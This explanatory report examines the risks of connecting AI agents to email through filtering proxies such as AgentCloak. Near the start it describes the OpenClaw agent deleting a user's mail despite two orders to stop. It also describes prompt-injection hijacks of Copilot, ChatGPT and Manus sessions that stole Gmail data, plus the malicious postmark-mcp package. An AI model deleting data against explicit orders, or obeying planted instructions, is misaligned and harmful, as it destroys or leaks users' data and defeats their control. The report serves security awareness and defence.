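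OpenClaw began deleting anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini hosting it to kill the processes. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete mail. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a Mobile World Congress speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. TechBriefly's figure seems the most likely, since Yue's own posts describe a deletion she interrupted.

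Yue thought the size of the inbox was to blame. When a long session fills the model's context, the program compresses the earlier text to make room (context compaction). Her instruction to wait was in that earlier text and was probably lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but was not sure she had found them all. This is one user's explanation of one incident, but in general the program may later shorten or drop anything a user types into a conversation.

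Compaction cannot remove a filter layer's rules, because they are not part of the conversation. AgentCloak, which OpenClaw can use, would have prevented the deletion because it has no tool for deleting mail. Even perfect filters and redaction would not have protected Yue's mail if the server had offered a delete tool. ryanfren is considering adding tools for archiving and labelling, with confirmation. Yue's experience is a good reason for AgentCloak to request that confirmation from the user directly, since a model can lose an instruction to ask.

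Her weeks of testing also could not reveal a failure that occurs only when the context is full, because the small inbox never filled it. The same caution applies to anyone who tests an agent or a filter on a nearly empty account before connecting it to fifteen years of mail.

### Other copies of the same mail

Turning off every other connection to the mailbox, such as a built-in Gmail connector or a logged-in browser, still leaves copies of the mail elsewhere. Desktop mail programs usually keep messages on the computer's disk, and an agent with permission to read files can open them without contacting the mail server. The bank statement that AgentCloak blocks may also be in the Downloads folder or a shared drive, and the clinic's appointment may be in the calendar.

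Many people give agents access to these places too. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. These figures don't show how many people had granted several kinds of access, but the overlap is probably large, because an agent that reads invitations is of limited use without access to the calendar.

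The United Nations University describes a demonstration in which researchers took control of a Copilot session and used it to reach linked accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar. Copilot extracted complete emails, some containing passwords that users had forwarded to themselves or to colleagues. Even if Copilot had gone through a filter, the filter would probably have missed these passwords, because passwords people choose follow no known format. Changing such a password and deleting the email is safer than relying on a filter to hide it.

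### The Copilot label failure

Filters can also fail at the one thing they promise. The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email and set a DLP policy that excludes labelled items from Copilot's answers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes how this normally works. When the author asked about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot reported an internal reference to it but would not disclose the contents, because the email had a label. (Even a correct refusal reveals that the message exists, much as a count of withheld results does.)

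In January 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. The main dates were:

- **21 January:** customers first reported the problem.
- **3 February:** Microsoft issued a service advisory, CW1226324.
- **10 February:** Microsoft said that a fix was rolling out.
- **24 February:** the date Microsoft set for its next update, by which it expected to have fixed the problem completely.

An error in Microsoft's code let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. The policy appears to have worked in other folders. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* gives 21 January as the start of the failure, but that is when customers reported it, so it may have begun earlier. Office 365 IT Pros wondered whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. At least twenty days passed between the first report and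 the fix.

One of the two exposed folders was Sent Items, where every confidential message a person sends normally ends up. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably had access to whole threads there, which would include other people's messages. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations were affected. It classed the problem as an advisory, which usually means a limited one.

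#### What Microsoft said about it

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot answers each user from mail they can open, so a colleague could not use the error to read someone else's drafts.

But the user's organization had set the policy to keep an AI system from processing sent mail that the user already had permission to read. Microsoft's statement therefore addresses which people had access, although the broken rule concerned software. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that did not block what it was set up to block. It did concede that Copilot is supposed to exclude protected content and had not done so.

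#### Why nobody noticed sooner

When this kind of filter fails, the failure is hard to notice. Copilot returns a good summary with no error message, the user recognises the contents because they wrote the email themselves, and no outsider turns up with the company's secrets. The author at Office 365 IT Pros writes about such systems professionally and runs a Microsoft 365 installation that was affected, yet did not notice the problem until a reader mentioned it in a comment. The fix had arrived by the time the author tested it.

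An administrator who had tested the policy with a labelled message in the inbox would have seen it work. A useful test has to cover every folder and be repeated after each software update. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, recommends asking Copilot the same question before and after switching the policy on, and warns that even then citations, titles and files uploaded with a question can still leak.

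AgentCloak users can run a similar test. They can send themselves a message with the subject "Reset your password" and an invented word in the body, reply to it so that a copy lands in the sent folder, and ask the agent to find the word. The test is more necessary with AgentCloak than with Copilot, because a small project has fewer customers to report a fault and ryanfren still lists audit logging, a record of what agents have read, as a future feature. Such a log should store message identifiers instead of the text, or it becomes another copy of the mail, as with Model Armor.

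### The filter as a new reader of the mail

AgentCloak reads mail that the agent never receives, so anyone who controls AgentCloak can get more from the mailbox than the agent ever could.

A tool's author can abuse this position, as a case from September 2025 shows. postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send mail through Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' software. Koi, a security company, found that version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every message to the author's own address. The agent and its user saw a normal confirmation that the mail had gone out. OSV's public database entry for the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that this version was the first to steal mail.

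Postmark had published a legitimate server of the same name on GitHub. The developer behind the malicious version copied its code and published the copy on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Someone who read the code on GitHub and then installed the package from npm would have run a different program from the one they had checked.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean versions had at most two days to earn users' trust. That doesn't fit Koi's description of a tool that earned trust over fifteen clean versions, or its suggestion that such tools can stay legitimate for months. People probably installed the package because it had the right name.

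Koi also guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, by about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, which barely changes the result because Koi counted only one week of downloads. The estimate is weak because Koi offers no evidence for the 20% or for the assumption that each active download belongs to a different organisation. Koi also sells software that detects such packages, so it benefits from a high estimate.

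SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the theft covered only mail that users sent through the server. A dishonest filter would be far worse, because it can read the inbox, including the login codes it claims to block. When Koi contacted the package's author, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but copies that people had already installed kept sending him mail.

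ryanfren's instructions avoid part of this risk, because users download AgentCloak's source code from GitHub and build the program themselves. The build still fetches other people's packages, any of which could change in the same way. Users can reduce the risk by installing a fixed version and updating only after checking what has changed.

### Flaws in honest mail servers

Even an honest author can introduce security flaws by mistake. Public vulnerability databases recorded these three in mail-related MCP servers within about six weeks in 2026. The severity scores use CVSS 4.0, which runs from 0 to 10.

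| Server | What an attacker could do | Published | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail-mcp-bridge | Reach files outside the intended folder | 29 April | 5.5 | Version 1.3.4 |
| mcp-google-workspace | Save attachments outside the intended folder | 1 June | 2.1 | A patch without a version number |
| AgenticMail's MCP server | Use the server's tools over the network without logging in | 12 June | 8.7 | Version 0.9.27 |

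The scores are approximate, since INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7386* (2026) rates the mail-mcp-bridge flaw 5.5 on this version of the scale but 7.3 on the previous one. NVD's *CVE-2026-7386 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database, reports that a working attack is public.

Both file flaws depend on what a tool call contains. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10277* explains that the server accepted whatever file name the caller supplied, so anyone who controlled the request could choose where the attachment went. With an agent, the model writes the request, and an attacker may influence the model through an email. A server should therefore check every argument as untrusted input. The official entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10277* (2026), also notes that the project releases changes continuously without version numbers, which makes it hard for users to tell whether they have the patch.

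An attacker could exploit the AgenticMail flaw without going through an agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-50287* (2026) records that the server, when started in its web mode, accepted requests from any remote program without authentication. AgenticMail gives agents their own email addresses and phone numbers, so an attacker would have got the agent's mail and not necessarily its owner's.

A filter has many of the same parts as these programs, and AgentCloak also accepts requests over the web. It requires a key, and according to ryanfren it stores only a hash of each key, a fingerprint that can't be turned back into the original. It can't hash the mail credentials, because it has to present the real ones to the mail provider.

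### Hosted and self-run proxies

A user can run AgentCloak themselves or use ryanfren's hosted version. For the self-run version, ryanfren promises that "Nothing leaves your machine". This is true of the filtering, but if the agent uses a cloud model, the model's provider still receives the filtered mail.

The hosted version of ryanfren's server stores the user's mail credentials and runs the filters. ryanfren says that no data goes to third parties, but the service's web address shows that it runs on the cloud platform Railway, so at least one other company operates the machines. ryanfren states plainly in the listing that users of the hosted version trust the server with their credentials and mail, and should run their own if they can't accept that.

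The damage a stolen credential can do depends on its type. AgentCloak's hosted version offers Gmail's OAuth sign-in by invitation only, so most new users will connect by IMAP with an app-specific password. An OAuth token is limited to its scopes, but IMAP has no equivalent of a read-only scope, and an app-specific password normally lets a program delete mail and often send it. AgentCloak's tools do neither, but that doesn't restrict someone who steals the password.

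A break-in at a hosted service can expose every customer's mailbox, while a break-in at a self-run proxy exposes only one. But a hosted operator can quickly patch a flaw for everyone, whereas a private user may never hear about it. Running the proxy oneself is the better choice for someone who regularly updates software and can keep the proxy on a machine the agent doesn't control. Others have to weigh the risks of a stranger's server against those of their own poorly maintained one, and may do best with their email provider's filters and permissions.

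#### The assessment Google requires

Google's developer policy, which explicitly covers MCP servers, gives users of hosted services some protection. Applications with restricted scopes, such as those for reading Gmail, must encrypt stored tokens and follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment, a set of security checks. Depending on how many people use the application, Google may also require a periodic assessment and a letter from an outside assessor it designates. Developers must tell Google promptly about any suspected unauthorised access, before they disclose it publicly.

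These checks are worth having, but they cover the application's security, not the quality of its filter. A proxy could pass them and still miss half the login codes. A periodic assessment would also be unlikely to catch a malicious update like the one in postmark-mcp, which came two days after the first upload.

Some proxies will never go through an assessment. ryanfren tells people who run their own copy to leave their Google application in testing mode, which needs no verification and only lets listed accounts sign in. That is reasonable for a program with one user. An IMAP connection with an app-specific password uses no OAuth scope, so it probably falls outside the requirement even when a hosted service stores the password for hundreds of people. Before using a hosted proxy, it is worth asking the operator whether an outside assessor has examined it and which connection types the assessment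 covered.

### Mail that left through ChatGPT's own systems

In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a way to get a victim's Gmail data out of ChatGPT without sending an email or contacting an outside website. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are separate for each user and have no direct access to the internet. Containers could fetch software through an internal OpenAI service and leave notes there that other users' containers could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point describing the service as "a shared clipboard".

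eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes an attack that began by getting a malicious instruction into the victim's session. The victim could paste in a prompt, open a shared conversation or use a custom version of ChatGPT that contained the instruction. When the victim then asked one ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, carried out the attacker's hidden task with the victim's permissions. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read mail from the connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session.

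The planted instruction never appeared in an email, so screening the mail for prompt injection would not have found it. The stolen text was not sent from the mailbox, so limits on sending and recipients would not have stopped the theft. The attacker could take only what the session could read, so a filter could at most have reduced the loss, and only if ChatGPT had read the mail through it instead of through its own Gmail connection.

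The victim's only clue was a small "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared beside the answer after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). The agent Manus had a similar weakness. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with disguised code, which it ran on its own server before warning the user. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

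OpenAI shut down the internal service involved, and Check Point confirmed that the channel was closed. This was the second such finding in six months. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had reported that data could leave ChatGPT's code environment for the public internet without the user's knowledge. Researchers demonstrated both leaks, and criminals may never have used either, but they are a reason to withhold login codes and bank mail even from an agent whose known ways of sending data are all closed. eSecurity Planet also recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts, so the user would see an unexpected request to open Gmail before any harm was done.

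### Does a filter encourage people to share more?

A person might connect their main mailbox to an agent only because a filter is in place. Whether this exposes more sensitive messages depends on what they would have connected without the filter. Suppose their minor account has 10 sensitive messages, their main account has 200, and the filter withholds 90% of sensitive messages. Without the filter, they connect only the minor account, and the agent can read 10 sensitive messages. With the filter, they connect the main account, and the agent can read 20.

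A filter with recall r reduces exposure only if the user shares fewer than 1/(1 − r) times as many sensitive messages as before. At 90% recall the limit is ten times as many, and this user shared twenty times as many. For someone who would have connected the main account anyway, the filter cuts the number of exposed sensitive messages from 200 to 20. The comparison leaves out the benefit of a more useful agent, which may justify some extra risk.

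Menlo's survey shows that many people give agents access to email, but it did not measure whether a filter changes that decision, so it doesn't show which case is more common. People were more careful with some other data, with 23% having given agents access to health apps and 20% to financial accounts, compared with 36% for email. Yet a mailbox holds much of the same information. AgentCloak's blocklist brings email access closer to what these people seem to want for their finances, but it has no rule for mail about their health.

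A filter's description can encourage too much confidence in it. In the listing, ryanfren promises that the agent gets useful access "without seeing credentials, sensitive financial data, PII, or prompt injection attacks". Further down the page, ryanfren explains that the prompt injection screening looks for 19 known patterns and attaches a warning without blocking anything, so the agent does see the attacks.

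Other companies can repeat a vendor's claims about its filters as if they were findings. PolicyLayer gives AgentCloak's email-reading tool a low severity rating because the server's redaction and cleaning "mitigate risk", but it bases this on the tool's description and cites no test of the filters. An administrator who relies on the rating might allow the tool without asking which messages get through.

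Users can avoid most of this effect by first deciding which accounts and folders they would let an agent read without a filter, and then adding the filter. If they wouldn't give an agent unfiltered access to their main mailbox, they should want evidence of what the filter misses, ideally from their own test messages, before granting filtered access.
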